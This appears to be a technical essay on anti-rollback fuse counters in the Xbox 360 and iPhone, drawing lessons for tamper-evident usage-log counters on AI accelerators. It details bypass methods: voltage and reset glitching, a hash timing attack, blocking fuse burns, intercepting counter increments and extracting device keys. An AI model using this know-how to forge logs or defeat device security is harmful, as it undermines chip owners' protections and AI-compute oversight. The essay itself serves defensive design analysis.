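# Anti-downgrade fuses in game consoles and smartphones, and what their record predicts for usage-log counters on AI chips

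## How a fuse counter blocks a downgrade, and the ways an owner can attack it

An anti-downgrade fuse is a memory bit inside a processor that can change only once, from 0 to 1. Since 2005, makers of game consoles and smartphones have used these fuses to keep owners from returning a device to older firmware, the low-level software that starts the device and controls its hardware. A security update burns one or more fuses, the processor counts the burned fuses at every start, and firmware with a version number below the count does not run. Owners have looked for ways around the count ever since. Their record is relevant to a newer proposal for a counter on AI accelerators (processors specialised for AI, such as data-center GPUs), which would stop a chip's owner from replacing the chip's usage log with an earlier version.

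### Why a valid signature is not enough

An owner who wants to run their own programs on a console usually needs a flaw in the maker's software. Updates repair flaws, so old firmware is more useful to them than new firmware. ReSwitched, a group of hackers working on Nintendo's Switch console, told owners in its *Very, very, very frequently asked questions* that, as a rule of thumb, "lower is better", and advised them to put off updating or buy an older console.

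The maker's main defence is the digital signature. The maker signs each firmware release with a private key, and the device runs only releases whose signatures it can verify with the matching public key. The device checks signatures in stages, known as a chain of trust. The chain starts with the boot ROM, the first code a processor runs, which is built into the chip at the factory and which the maker can almost never repair afterwards. The boot ROM verifies a small loader and runs it, the loader verifies the next program, and so on up to the operating system. Changing a single bit of any program in the chain invalidates its signature.

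Old firmware passes all of these tests because a signature that was genuine at release still verifies years later. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a guide to the rollback protection on the company's processors, notes that obsolete programs still have credentials that satisfy secure boot, so a maker needs a separate way to control versions. A maker could instead retire the old signing key, but that would also disable every sound release signed with it, and the chip would still need a permanent place to record the retirement.

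The maker puts a version number inside the signed part of each release, where the owner cannot edit it without breaking the signature. The device compares this number with one it stores itself. The stored number must be kept in memory that physically cannot return to an earlier state, because the owner can copy ordinary flash storage and later write the old copy back.

### Burning and reading a fuse

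IBM introduced the electrically programmable fuse, or eFuse, in 2004. According to the IEEE overview *eFuse*, it is typically a thin strip of polysilicon coated with cobalt silicide. A strong current moves atoms along the strip, an effect called electromigration, and breaks the circuit. Older fuses needed a laser station, but an eFuse needs only current, so a finished chip can burn one during an update in a customer's home. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) reports a programming time of 20 microseconds at 1.5 volts for a 4,096-bit IBM design.

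An antifuse, by contrast, starts as an open circuit and begins to conduct when a programming voltage breaks down a thin insulating layer in a transistor. Sources disagree on the mechanism. *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025), Raspberry Pi's white paper on its RP2350 microcontroller, describes antifuses as storing charge, like flash memory. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), the security researchers Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues classify the cells they imaged as breakdown antifuses, in which programming changes the structure. Fuses and antifuses are both one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, and either can be used for an anti-downgrade counter.

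Software rarely reads the fuses directly. At power-on, a sensing circuit measures each fuse and copies the results into registers, which the rest of the chip reads. In a design by the chip maker Microchip, 255 fuses feed one register that holds their count as an 8-bit number, and firmware can read that register but not write to it. By contrast, NXP's *Anti-Rollback Feature on i.MX RT700* (2026) lists a setting that lets software overwrite the register copy without changing the fuse, unless the device maker burns lock bits to prevent it. Because the chip relies on these copies, the copying step is also a weak point. *Security Highlight* (2025), published by Keysight, which sells security-testing equipment, calls it a common place to attack.

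### The version check

Let b be the number of burned fuses and v the version number in the firmware image. The processor applies this rule:

- If v is less than b, it refuses the image.
- If v equals b, it runs the image.
- If v is greater than b, it runs the image and burns v − b more fuses.

After a successful start, the new count is max(b, v), so it never falls. RS-Key, an independent project built on the RP2350, describes the same behaviour in that chip's boot ROM, with 48 fuses for the count. Some makers burn fewer fuses than the release's version number. The *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* from CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip designs, lets a release numbered 10 carry a minimum of 7, and the chip burns fuses only up to 7. Because a burn can't be undone, this lets the maker withdraw a bad release before any chip has burned fuses up to that release's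 number.

The fuses store the count in a thermometer code, in which bits are burned in order from one end, so four fuses have five possible states.

| Count b | Fuses | Firmware that still starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | version 0 and above |
| 1 | 1000 | version 1 and above |
| 2 | 1100 | version 2 and above |
| 3 | 1110 | version 3 and above |
| 4 | 1111 | version 4 and above |

For example, a device in state 1100 runs version 2 but not version 1. When the owner installs version 3, the device burns the third fuse and its state becomes 1110. Version 2 no longer runs. Running it again would require changing the third bit from 1 back to 0, but a burned fuse can't be restored.

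A fuse counter can't use ordinary binary numbers, because counting from 1 to 2 means going from 01 to 10, which clears a bit, and a burned fuse can't be reset. In any code, each step up must set at least one new bit, so N fuses allow at most N steps. NXP provides 64 levels for critical updates and 256 for minor ones. A device that runs out of fuses keeps enforcing the highest value but can no longer raise it. Security updates that justify burning a fuse come perhaps a few times a year, so a few dozen fuses last the life of the product.

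A power failure during a burn does little harm, because the count at worst stays the same and the device finishes the burn at the next start. CHIPS Alliance recommends using three fuses for each bit and reading the bit as 1 if any of them has burned, because a fuse is far more likely to stick at 0 than to flip to 1 on its own.

### From firmware to a usage log

A log counter applies the same idea to a record of events. Suppose an accelerator writes one entry per day to its storage, signs the log with a secret device key, and raises a counter inside the chip with every entry. The owner copies the storage on Tuesday evening. On Wednesday they run a job they want to hide, then restore Tuesday's copy.

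| Moment | Log in storage | Counter in chip |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, after the job | entry 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday, after the job | entries 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Wednesday, after the job | entries 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Wednesday night, after the restore | entries 1 and 2 | 3 |

The restored log is authentic because the chip signed it on Tuesday, so only the counter reveals the fraud. Restoring old, validly signed state is called a replay or rollback attack. The standard remedy in data storage is a counter that cannot go down, as in *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019).

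The test for a usage log is stricter than the one for firmware. A firmware version may be higher than the fuse count, but the number of the newest log entry, n, must equal the counter, c. If n is below c, someone has restored an old copy of the log. If n is above c, the counter failed to rise, either because of tampering or because the power went out after the entry was written but before the counter was raised. The design has to tolerate accidental power cuts without letting the owner exploit deliberate ones.

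A mismatch between the counter and the log shows that entries are missing, but not what they contained. It also matters only if it has consequences. A console refuses old firmware by itself, but the person who needs to know the state of a usage log is far away. That person needs remote attestation, a signed statement from the chip about its identity and software, here extended to include the counter. The request should include a nonce, a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot resend an old answer. The counter also cannot be used to detect a job that never produced an entry. The log's completeness depends on the firmware that writes it, which is one reason an accelerator would need the ordinary firmware check as well. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes such a check to stop owners from returning to firmware that lacks the paper's licensing mechanism.

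Fuses also run out much sooner in this use. At one tick an hour, 255 fuses last less than eleven days. A designer can make the counter tick less often, but then the owner can rewind anything since the last tick. The alternative is a counter in rewritable memory, behind circuitry that accepts only increments. *CRISP* (2024), a design for rollback-protected cloud storage, surveys existing counters of this kind. It finds that those in Intel's secure enclaves and in security chips are slow and wear out early, while those in eMMC flash storage are faster and last much longer. All of them rely on a circuit's design to keep the number from going down, whereas a fuse counter relies on a physically broken link.

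A widely used counter of this kind protects the PIN on Windows laptops. The trusted platform module (TPM), which guards the computer's secrets, locks after 32 wrong guesses and then, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows one more every ten minutes. In many laptops the TPM is a program inside the processor and keeps its state, in effect a small log of failed guesses, encrypted in a flash chip on the motherboard. Anyone who opens the laptop can copy that state, guess PINs, and then restore the copy to erase the record of those guesses. Newer flash chips contain a replay-protected counter to prevent this. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) tested that counter and its alternatives on nine computers.

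Seven of the nine detected a restored copy. Their TPMs discarded the stale contents and started afresh, which is safe for a PIN because the secrets behind it become unavailable too. But if a usage log started afresh, its owner would get the blank history they wanted. The counters in the flash chips also return to zero when incremented past their 32-bit maximum. Reaching the maximum took about four weeks of nonstop increments on chips from Winbond and about six on chips from Macronix and GigaDevice. The industry standard for these counters does not specify what should happen at the maximum.

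### Six routes of attack

Consoles and phones are a precedent for log counters because the adversary is the owner, who has the device in hand, as much time as they like, and full control of its power supply. A log counter on an accelerator would also have to be owner-adversarial, meaning designed to withstand attacks by such an owner.

Published threat models often cover less than an owner can do. The CHIPS Alliance specification assumes an attacker who controls the flash chip, recovery interface and network server through which firmware arrives. An owner also controls the voltage. The table groups an owner's possible attacks into six routes.

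| Route | What it does to firmware | What it does to a log |
|---|---|---|
| Run code before the check | The attacker's code loads old firmware and never compares v with b | The chip works without writing entries or raising the counter |
| Corrupt the check | The chip skips or botches the comparison and old firmware starts | The chip accepts an old log as current |
| Corrupt the fuse reading | The registers hold a lower count than the fuses | The counter seems to match the restored copy |
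| Prevent the burn | The new version runs but b stays low, so the old version still passes | The log grows while the counter stands still, so an old copy still matches |
| Replace the storage or the chip | Old firmware slips in after the check, or runs on a processor with fewer burned fuses | An old log returns along with its old counter, or a chip with a clean history takes over |
| Extract the device key and imitate the chip | The owner can decrypt firmware or pose as an updated device, but the real chip still refuses old versions | The owner signs any log with any count |

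**Running code before the check** bypasses the fuse count without changing any fuses. ReSwitched told Switch owners that the fuses could not be reset and could be bypassed only by gaining control before an early loader reads them or by disrupting the check itself. A flaw in the boot ROM is the best starting point because the boot ROM runs first and the maker cannot patch it in devices already sold. Early code can often read secrets that later code cannot. On the RP2350, for instance, a program can use a decryption key and then lock it until the next reset, but code that runs before the lock can still read the key. On a chip with a usage-log counter, an attacker who ran code this early could use the chip's genuine keys to sign a false history.

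**Corrupting the check** usually means fault injection, or glitching. *Bypassing Secure Boot Using Fault Injection* (Timmers, 2016) defines it as "introducing faults in a target to alter its intended behavior", and gives the example of a line of code that opens a door if a key is correct. The attacker disturbs the processor as it evaluates the "if", so that the door can open with a wrong key. The disturbance can be a short drop in supply voltage, a false pulse on the clock line, an electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the chip, or a laser aimed at the exposed silicon. Most attempts fail or crash the device, so attackers automate them. On consoles they use a modchip, a small added circuit board that repeats the attack each time the console starts.

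Makers build in defences against these attacks, and Raspberry Pi paid people to test those in its RP2350 chip. The chip has four glitch detectors that reset it, and a coprocessor that verifies that code runs in the right order. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 for a secret stored in the chip's antifuses. Nobody claimed the prize within the month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, all of which needed physical access. In one, a voltage glitch skipped a single instruction, and the boot ROM treated an ordinary restart request as a special one that runs code from an address the attacker chose, with no signature check. In another, a laser pulse made the chip check the signature of data other than the program it was about to run. Hextree, a team the company commissioned,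 found that even at the highest sensitivity the detectors missed enough voltage glitches to keep attacks feasible, and that localised electromagnetic pulses did not trip them at all. The company afterwards lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and of what laser attacks cost. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, describe five attacks on the chip in all.

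**Corrupting the fuse reading** leaves the comparison intact but gives it a wrong number. One of the RP2350 winners did this by cutting power to the antifuse array during the copying step. Werling and colleagues got a similar result on the flash counters in laptops, where about one glitch in ten made GigaDevice's chip return a count below the true one with a valid signature. The signature can't reveal the error because the chip signs the count after it has been corrupted. The team still judged the attack impractical on the laptops it examined, because the false values varied and an attacker would have had to hit one exact number repeatedly. A firmware check is easier to defeat, because any count at or below the old version's number lets that version run.

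**Preventing the burn** has to happen before the event that the owner wants to undo. Reliability features can make this easier. Before NVIDIA's start-up code burns a fuse, it checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature. If any of them is out of range, it carries on starting and tries again next time. An owner who controls the power and cooling could in principle prevent the burn indefinitely by keeping one of them out of range. Werling and colleagues blocked increments in practice on laptops with AMD processors. They placed a small circuit, built around a $5 microcontroller board, between the processor and the flash chip that holds the counter. The circuit discarded each increment and reported success. This worked because the flash chip signs its answer when the processor asks for the count, but not its acknowledgement of an increment, and AMD's processors never ask for the count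 after an increment. With the counter frozen, an old copy of the TPM's state stayed valid, so finding a four-digit PIN would take at most 40 hours, compared with 69 days under the ten-minute rule. Intel's processors do read the count back, and AMD could add the same check through a firmware update.

An owner who can trigger burns can also raise the counter too far. NVIDIA's software disables further burning before the operating system starts, to prevent what the company calls malicious over-ratcheting. With firmware, an owner who did this would mostly hurt themselves. But once a log counter reached its maximum, it could no longer be used to distinguish one day's log from the next.

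**Replacing the storage or the chip** exploits the gap between what the processor checks and what it later uses. Raspberry Pi warns that an attacker could connect two flash chips, let the processor verify the genuine one and then switch to the other. Copying a program into internal memory before checking it closes that gap. Logs are more exposed when the counter is missing or sits outside the processor. Rewriting the flash was enough to make two of the nine computers in the laptop study accept an old copy of the TPM's state. Both were AMD desktops whose flash chips had no counter. Swapping the processor is harder to exploit, because makers commonly encrypt a device's storage with a key unique to its processor, so a new chip cannot read the old log. But an owner could still present the new chip's short, clean log as the only one, unless the inspector knows which chips to expect.

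**Extracting the device key** is the attack for which firmware and logs differ most. Checking a firmware signature requires only a public key, so someone who learns every secret in a console still cannot make its boot ROM accept an old version. A log, however, can be trusted only while the device's key stays secret. A voltage glitch made Winbond's flash chips leak their key in about a second, and Werling and colleagues then forged whatever count they wanted on a laptop with an Intel processor. One glitch was enough because Intel's processors derive the same session key at every start. Forging the counter cut the worst-case time to guess a six-digit disk-encryption PIN from 19 years to 20 days. Fixing the leak would require redesigned chips, and no manufacturer had committed to a fix by the time of publication.

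Keys in OTP memory are harder to extract, but it can be done. Zonenberg's team at the security company IOActive imaged the RP2350's antifuses with a focused ion beam and could tell whether at least one bit in a neighbouring pair was set. The method requires opening the package and has a moderate chance of destroying the chip. Raspberry Pi advises giving every device its own key, so that a successful extraction compromises only that device. This protects a log counter less, because a chip's owner needs only that chip's key to rewrite its history.

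## 2005 to 2011: the Xbox 360 and its lockdown counters

Microsoft released the Xbox 360 in November 2005 with 768 fuse bits inside its main processor. Some of these bits form two anti-rollback counters, which hackers call lockdown counters. One covers the console's bootloader and the other its system updates. Owners got past the update counter in 2007, but the bootloader counter still blocks some downgrades. Both counters use the same kind of fuse, and the successful attacks did not change the burned fuses.

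### Twelve sets of fuses

Much of the public knowledge about these fuses comes from Free60, a volunteer project to run Linux and home-made programs on the console. Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets* divides the 768 bits into 12 sets of 64 and prints the values from one console. Each set appears as 16 hexadecimal digits, one for every four fuses, so F means four burned fuses and 0 means four intact ones.

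| Set | Value in this console | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | C0FFFFFFFFFFFFFF | Factory settings |
| 01 | 0F0F0F0F0F0F0FF0 | Retail or developer console |
| 02 | 0F00000000000000 | Bootloader counter |
| 03 and 04 | 9FB0174015744DAF | First half of the console key, stored twice |
| 05 and 06 | D569BAD6958DAE9D | Second half of the console key, stored twice |
| 07 | FFFF000000000000 | Update counter |
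| 08 to 11 | 0000000000000000 | Update counter, still unused |

Set 01 ends in F0, which marks this as a retail console. On a developer's machine it would end in 0F. Microsoft burned sets 00 and 01 at the factory, and these sets also disable the processor's debugging port. Sets 03 to 06 hold the two halves of a 128-bit device key, which differs from console to console. Set 07 starts with four Fs, so the console had installed four updates since version 4548.

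The update counter has 5 × 16 = 80 digits. Each update uses one digit, so there was room for about 80 updates, and this console had 76 left. Four fuses per update fits the dump, because the five sets contain 320 fuses. Free60 describes the fuses as burning in groups of eight, but 80 updates would then take 640. Redundancy is a plausible reason for using more than one fuse per update, as in the CHIPS Alliance recommendation of three fuses per bit.

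Microsoft originally planned to burn an update fuse only when it fixed a critical flaw, but then burned one with every update. It burned a fuse in set 02 only when it replaced the bootloader, which was rare.

### What the console key could change

At power-on, the boot ROM verifies the bootloader, which sits in ordinary flash memory. The bootloader verifies a second loader, which assembles the system from the base version that shipped with the first consoles, numbered 1888, and a later update. The bootloader and the update each carry a number to compare with the fuses. If an update's number doesn't equal the fuse count, the console stops and flashes red lights. Like the check on a usage log, this test requires equality, which makes it stricter than the usual firmware check.

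Microsoft signed the part of the bootloader that contains its number with the company's private key, so an owner who edits the number breaks the signature. Microsoft did not sign the update's number and only encrypted that part of the flash with the console key, so an owner who knows the key can decrypt it, change the number and encrypt it again.

Suppose the owner of the console in the table has an old update that carries the number 1. The console's fuse count is 4, so it rejects the update. If the owner changes the 1 to a 4, the console starts the old version, with no change to its fuses.

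Free60's *Timing Attack* quotes a hacker called arnezami, who explained that the key let an owner choose among Microsoft's versions but not alter any of them, so it did not let owners run their own programs.

Anyone who learned an Xbox 360's secrets could defeat its update counter, a weakness that most firmware counters don't have but usage logs do.

Owners wanted to downgrade because two old versions of the system software had a flaw in the hypervisor, the small privileged program that decides what code may run. DeBusschere and McCambridge (2012) explain in *Modern Game Console Exploitation* that the hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit number from a program, but then used all 64. CXSecurity's *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2007) lists the affected versions as 4532, released on 31 October 2006, and 4548, released a month later. Microsoft fixed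 the flaw in version 4552 on 9 January 2007, six days after its discoverer disclosed the details.

On either flawed version, a modified disc of the game *King Kong* gave an owner full control of the console, including access to the fuses and therefore to the console key. But once a console had updated to version 4552, its owner could read the key only by downgrading, which itself required the key.

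### The timing attack of 2007

Arnezami found a way around this problem in the base version, and a hacker called Robinsod built the measuring equipment. Version 1888 also has a number that the console compares with its update fuses. This number is normally zero and is stored in a block of "pairing data", which ties the flash contents to one console. An owner could write the current fuse count into that block, but could not compute the block's new 16-byte authentication hash without the console key.

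The console compared the stored hash byte by byte with the correct one. According to Free60, the comparison took about 2,200 microseconds longer when a byte was right. An owner could try values for the first byte until the comparison took longer, keep that value and go on to the second byte.

A byte has 256 possible values, so the most guesses an owner could need was:

16 × 256 = 4,096

On average the right value turns up about halfway through, after 128 tries per byte, or 2,048 for all 16 bytes. Each guess took about two seconds, because the equipment had to rewrite part of the flash and restart the console. The average search therefore took about 68 minutes, close to the 70 minutes that Free60 gives as normal. Without the timing difference, the owner would have had to guess all 16 bytes at once. With 2^128 possibilities at two seconds each, an average search would take around 10^31 years.

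The attack produced a valid hash for one edited block but did not reveal the key. With that hash, the console started version 1888 despite its burned fuses. The owner could then install 4532 or 4548, run the *King Kong* exploit and read the key. After that, they could install the newest update and return to an older one at any time. An hour of guessing therefore permanently defeated the console's update counter.

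Arnezami at first thought Microsoft couldn't repair this, because the weak comparison was in a bootloader it had already signed and shipped, and owners could always reinstall that bootloader. Another hacker, tmbinc, pointed out that Microsoft could release a corrected bootloader and burn a fuse in set 02 to stop the old one from running. Arnezami agreed, since Microsoft's signature appeared to cover the bootloader's number.

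Microsoft did not do this at once. Its autumn 2007 update left the bootloader unchanged, and updated consoles remained vulnerable. New consoles with the Falcon motherboard, however, came with a corrected bootloader. Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* compares bootloader versions 1920 and 1921 and finds only one change. Microsoft had replaced the comparison function in two places, so that an owner could no longer work out the hash by timing the comparison.

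### Removing the resistor

Some owners tried to stop the counter from rising by removing a small resistor on the motherboard, labelled R6T3. Burning a fuse takes a special voltage, and this resistor is part of the circuit that switches the voltage on. Without it, the processor can't burn fuses.

In the 2007 discussion, one participant suggested fitting a switch that would be on in normal use and off when an update arrived. Tmbinc replied that this would not work, because the console could check whether the fuse had burned and did not need to detect the resistor. If the fuse count is 4 and the owner installs an update numbered 5 with the switch off, the burn fails and the count stays at 4. The numbers then do not match at the next start, and the console may refuse to start.

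Owners later ran into this problem. Free60 reports that consoles without R6T3 stopped with error E80 after the autumn 2008 update, and that putting the resistor back usually fixed them. The AMD laptops that Werling and colleagues attacked lacked this defence because their processors never read the counter after trying to raise it.

Tmbinc also noted that the owner of a stuck console could write back the flash contents from before the update. The old number, 4, would again match the fuses. On a console, this only undid the update. With a usage log, the same step would erase the record of a job, so checking at the next start would be too late. The chip would have to raise the counter and confirm the new value before it began the job.

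Removing the R6T3 resistor also came to protect owners of modified consoles from accidentally installing a later update that closed the security hole they were using. 360-HQ's guide for these consoles, *xbox360 homebrew 71 Freeboot*, told owners to put the resistor back before an update they wanted, since the update would fail without it, and then to take it out again.

### The SMC/JTAG hack of 2009

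The *King Kong* exploit needed a modified disc at every start, and the timing attack no longer worked on consoles with the corrected bootloader. Free60's next hack removed both limits, starting home-made programs in under five seconds, without a game disc, on every hardware type then on sale. It had to get the flawed version 4532 running on an updated console and then trigger the flaw automatically.

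Microsoft had made the downgrade possible by leaving a factory mode in the bootloader, which skipped the pairing check if the pairing data were all zeros. The company presumably used this mode before a new console had a key. At first the mode was of little use to hackers, because it ignored updates and ran only version 1888, which did not contain the hypervisor flaw. Then Microsoft released bootloader 1920, which made the next loader harder to read by including the console key in its encryption. But 1920 was still open to the timing attack, so hackers recovered the key of one such console and decrypted the loader. They found that the factory mode now applied updates if the update's pairing data were also zero.

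An owner could thus start version 4532 without the console key, however many update fuses had burned. They did need a decrypted copy of the loader that matched their bootloader, and they couldn't extract it on newer consoles. Free60's members reconstructed most of the missing loaders by hand. They took the 1920 loader, made the changes they expected Microsoft to have made, and checked the result against the hash stored in the newer bootloader, which would match only if they had reproduced the program exactly.

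To trigger the flaw without a game, the hackers had to write data into memory from outside the processor. The console has a small auxiliary chip, the system management controller (SMC), which is always on and runs the fans and power button. It could start a copy from flash into memory but could not set the destination. JTAG, a hardware test port on the graphics chip, could set the destination, but the bootloader disabled the port before the vulnerable system was running. They therefore set the destination early through JTAG and had the SMC start the copy later, when the system requested the time from it.

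This hack still depended on the bootloader counter. Free60 states that the bootloader had to pass the check against set 02, and Microsoft used that check to close the hole. On 11 August 2009, before the hack was public, Microsoft released an update that replaced the bootloader on consoles already sold. *Dangerous Xbox 360 Update Killing Homebrew* (2009), by Free60's leaders Felix Domke and Michael Steil, warned owners not to install it. Domke and Steil wrote that no earlier update had overwritten this part of the flash. They said that about one bootloader update in a thousand goes wrong on other systems, and predicted that this one would ruin tens of thousands of consoles. That risk may explain why Microsoft had waited so long to use the stronger counter.

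The new loader also contained a blocklist of the two flawed versions, 4532 and 4548. Even with the console key, an owner could not restore the previous bootloader. A newly burned fuse in set 02 ruled it out, and the owner could not change the bootloader's number because Microsoft's signature covered it. Free60 advised anyone whose console had taken the update to use it for games and get another one for hacking.

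A fuse can block a downgrade only after the owner has installed the update that burns it. Microsoft got most owners to install it by requiring it for new games and online play. Consoles without the update became scarce, and in May 2010 the blog post *Doing that SMC hack* described getting hold of one before they had all been thrown away, sold or updated.

### The reset glitch of 2011

With the known flaws closed, the remaining option was to disturb the processor itself. A hacker called GliGli published the method in 2011, in Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*. A long signal on a processor's reset line restarts it, but GliGli found that a very short one makes the Xbox 360's processor carry out an instruction wrongly instead of restarting.

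The target was again a comparison of hashes. Each loader computes the hash of the next program and compares it with a stored value. On the original, larger consoles the attack went as follows:

1. The owner puts a modified loader in flash, which would normally fail the comparison.
2. As the console starts, an added circuit board slows the processor by a factor of 128.
3. The board waits for the comparison to begin, counts to a set moment and sends a reset pulse of 100 nanoseconds.
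4. The comparison reports no difference, the processor returns to normal speed, and the modified loader runs.

Slowing the processor makes the pulse more precise. If every instruction takes 128 times as long, a 100-nanosecond pulse disturbs no more of the program than a 0.8-nanosecond pulse would at normal speed.

GliGli thought the pulse affected the comparison. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* describes later experiments that showed the comparison instruction was immune. The pulse instead corrupted an instruction that moved the result from one register to another, and the result became zero. Zero meant "no difference", so the modified program passed.

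About one try in four succeeded. On the older consoles that usually meant less than 30 seconds from power-on, though it could take a few minutes. Microsoft had limited the number of tries: after five failed starts, the console gave up and showed its red lights. If each try succeeds independently with a probability of 25%, the chance of at least one success in five is:

1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%

With the limit on failed attempts in place, nearly a quarter of sessions would have ended in red lights. But the SMC enforced that limit, and its firmware was unsigned, so GliGli could replace it with a version that restarted the console until the glitch worked. The chance that 20 tries in a row all fail is 0.3%. A limit on failed attempts is useful against glitching only if the owner can't rewrite the code that counts them.

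### Why Microsoft could not revoke it

In 2010 Microsoft introduced a smaller model, the Slim, and split its bootloader into two parts, CB_A and CB_B. The boot ROM verifies CB_A, which then verifies CB_B by its hash. GliGli's board glitched this second check so that the console ran a modified CB_B.

CB_B was encrypted with the console key, which the hackers did not have. The cipher, RC4, combines the program with a stream of pseudorandom bits by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕). If p is the original program, k the stream and c the encrypted result, then c = p ⊕ k. Anyone who knows both p and c can compute k = c ⊕ p and encrypt a program of their own, p′, as k ⊕ p′. The hackers guessed correctly that CB_B began with the same bytes as the bootloader of the older consoles, which they had already decrypted. This let them insert a short piece of code that read out the console key, which they used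 to decrypt the rest of CB_B.

Microsoft could not fix this vulnerability as it had fixed the one in 2009, because CB_A lacked the fuse check and so the console never compared it with the revocation fuses. The company could sign a CB_A with a sturdier hash comparison, but owners could write the old, still validly signed CB_A back to flash. Burning more fuses would not help, since no code that ran before the glitch checked them. Only the boot ROM could have rejected the old CB_A, but XenonLibrary's *Bootloaders* notes that the ROM is inside the processor and cannot be modified.

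The bootloader counter still worked as designed, but it protected too late a stage of the boot process. A log counter on an accelerator would have the same weakness if the earliest replaceable program were exempt from the version check. An owner could keep a vulnerable copy of that program forever, and everything that runs later, including the code that writes the log, would depend on that copy.

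Microsoft later updated the older consoles to use the split bootloader. The update stopped the first form of the glitch, but it also gave those consoles a CB_A that no fuse could revoke, and the method used on the Slim then worked on them too.

### From modchips to RGH3

Hackers spent the next ten years making the glitch more reliable. On Slim consoles, they could not at first find the signal that slowed the processor by a factor of 128, so they lowered the frequency of its reference clock, which slowed it only about threefold. This version, RGH2, often took several minutes to start a console. Positive Labs attributes part of this delay to the clock, whose frequency fluctuated slightly after a change of speed, enough to disrupt the timing of the pulse.

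A modchip maker called Team Xecuter aimed the glitch at the fuse check. Its product, R-JTAG, corrupted the comparison so that an older type of console accepted a bootloader that the fuses in set 02 had revoked, and then used the 2009 hack. The bootloader counter had still worked after the loss of the console key, but it did not stop this attack. The bypass lasted for only one start, so the modchip had to repeat it every time.

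In 2021, circuit diagrams of the Slim turned up on a modding forum and showed where to find the missing signal, which slowed the Slim's processor by a factor of 640. With that signal, consoles with a modchip started almost immediately. The Positive Labs article recounts how its author then looked for a way to do without the modchip. The SMC, the console's fan and power controller, has its own connection to the processor's reset line, and its firmware is easy to replace. The resulting method, RGH3, uses the SMC to glitch the processor.

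The SMC is poorly suited to this because it needs at least four cycles of its 48 MHz clock, or 83 nanoseconds, to make a pulse, and it can't time the pulse as finely as a modchip can. RGH3 compensates by combining both ways of slowing the processor, for a total factor of roughly 2,500 on Slim models. It also shortens the wait before each pulse by putting a 144-byte loader in front of the real one, since CB_A hashes a shorter program faster. The console can now make about one attempt per second. Slim models usually start at once, and most older ones within a few seconds. The modified systems that RGH3 starts can also report false fuse values to the software that runs after them.

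RGH3 needs a soldering iron but no added chip, and the author paid around $30 for a used console. It does not work on the two earliest motherboards, Xenon and Zephyr. The last motherboard, Winchester, is immune to the reset glitch, and its retail version lacks the signals that earlier attacks relied on. Microsoft could make this change only in new hardware, and it designed its next console, the Xbox One, to resist glitching.

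### Bad Update and what it could not undo

For eighteen years after the *King Kong* flaw, nobody published another way to take over the hypervisor with software alone. In early 2025 a hacker called Grimdoomer released one, Bad Update. It works on the newest system version, 17559, which dates from November 2019, so the owner does not have to downgrade, and the fuse counters do not prevent the attack.

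The attack still used old signed code. The hypervisor can run small programs, signed by Microsoft, that carry out special tasks such as installing an update. According to Grimdoomer's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* on icode4.coffee, these programs typically have no version check, so an owner can run them on any system version. Grimdoomer collected about 85 old update packages and found about 25 such programs in them, including the one that installs a new bootloader. Microsoft had added fuses to stop owners from running old systems, but it left these old programs usable.

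The bootloader program needs slightly more than 64 KB of working memory to unpack compressed data. The console's best-protected memory, which detects tampering, comes in blocks of exactly 64 KB, so the program uses memory that is encrypted but not checked for changes. The encryption varies with a 10-bit number, so the same data at a given address can take only 1,024 encrypted forms until the console restarts. Grimdoomer's exploit is a replay attack on this memory. It has the console encrypt a chosen value, saves the encrypted result, and runs the program repeatedly until the same 10-bit number comes up again. It then writes the saved result over a pointer in the working memory, which makes the program unpack its data over the hypervisor.

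The exploit has to change the pointer at the right instant. It succeeded about 35% of the time and could take 20 to 30 minutes, and the owner has to repeat it after every restart. It starts from a modified saved game, so the owner doesn't have to open the console. By October 2025, according to Free60's *Bad Update Hack*, a newer starting point needed no game and usually produced a result within two minutes. Microsoft had not released a newer system version by then.

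Bad Update also gives owners their console key, and with it the old power over the update counter. ceilingtilefan (2025), in *Downgrading to Older Kernels/Dashboards with Xbox 360 Bad Update*, explains how to return a console to an earlier system version, mostly for nostalgia. One reader tested a range of versions on a console with a Zephyr motherboard:

| System version | Result |
|---|---|
| 4532 and 4548 | Not tried, because the loader blocks them |
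| 4552 to 6770 | Starts, but newer disc-drive firmware causes an error |
| 7371 and 8498 | Starts (7371 with the same disc-drive error) |
| 8955 to 14717 | Does not start |
| 15574 and 16203 | Starts |

Some system versions probably don't work with the bootloader, which the owner has to leave in place, and that would explain this pattern. The update counter can't explain it, because a counter blocks everything below a certain version, and here some old versions start while many newer ones don't. Ceilingtilefan warns that the bootloader can't be downgraded, so the 2009 hack stays blocked. The owner has full control of the running system and knows the console key, but an older bootloader's number still wouldn't match the fuses in set 02, and only Microsoft can sign a new bootloader.

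## 2008 to 2020: iPhones, server approval and counters kept outside the processor

Every installation of iOS, the iPhone's system software, needs an approval that Apple signs for that one phone. Apple stops approving old versions after it releases new ones, so it can block most downgrades without burning a fuse for each release. Owners at first got around this by saving approvals and reusing them later. Reusing saved data also worked against the iPhone's count of wrong passcodes, which is the closest precedent on a phone for a log counter. Apple eventually moved that count into a separate security chip.

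### How a phone gets approval for one version

In 2008 Apple signed iOS 2 once for all phones and did nothing to prevent downgrades. The usual remedy would have been a version check, but Apple wanted more than that, according to *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?* by Jay Freeman (saurik), who developed Cydia, an app store for jailbroken phones (phones whose owners have removed Apple's restrictions). Apple's objection, he writes, was that a version check lets an owner stay on an old release for years and then move to any later one, including one with a known flaw. Starting with the iPhone 3GS in 2009, Apple instead decided at each installation which versions a phone could have.

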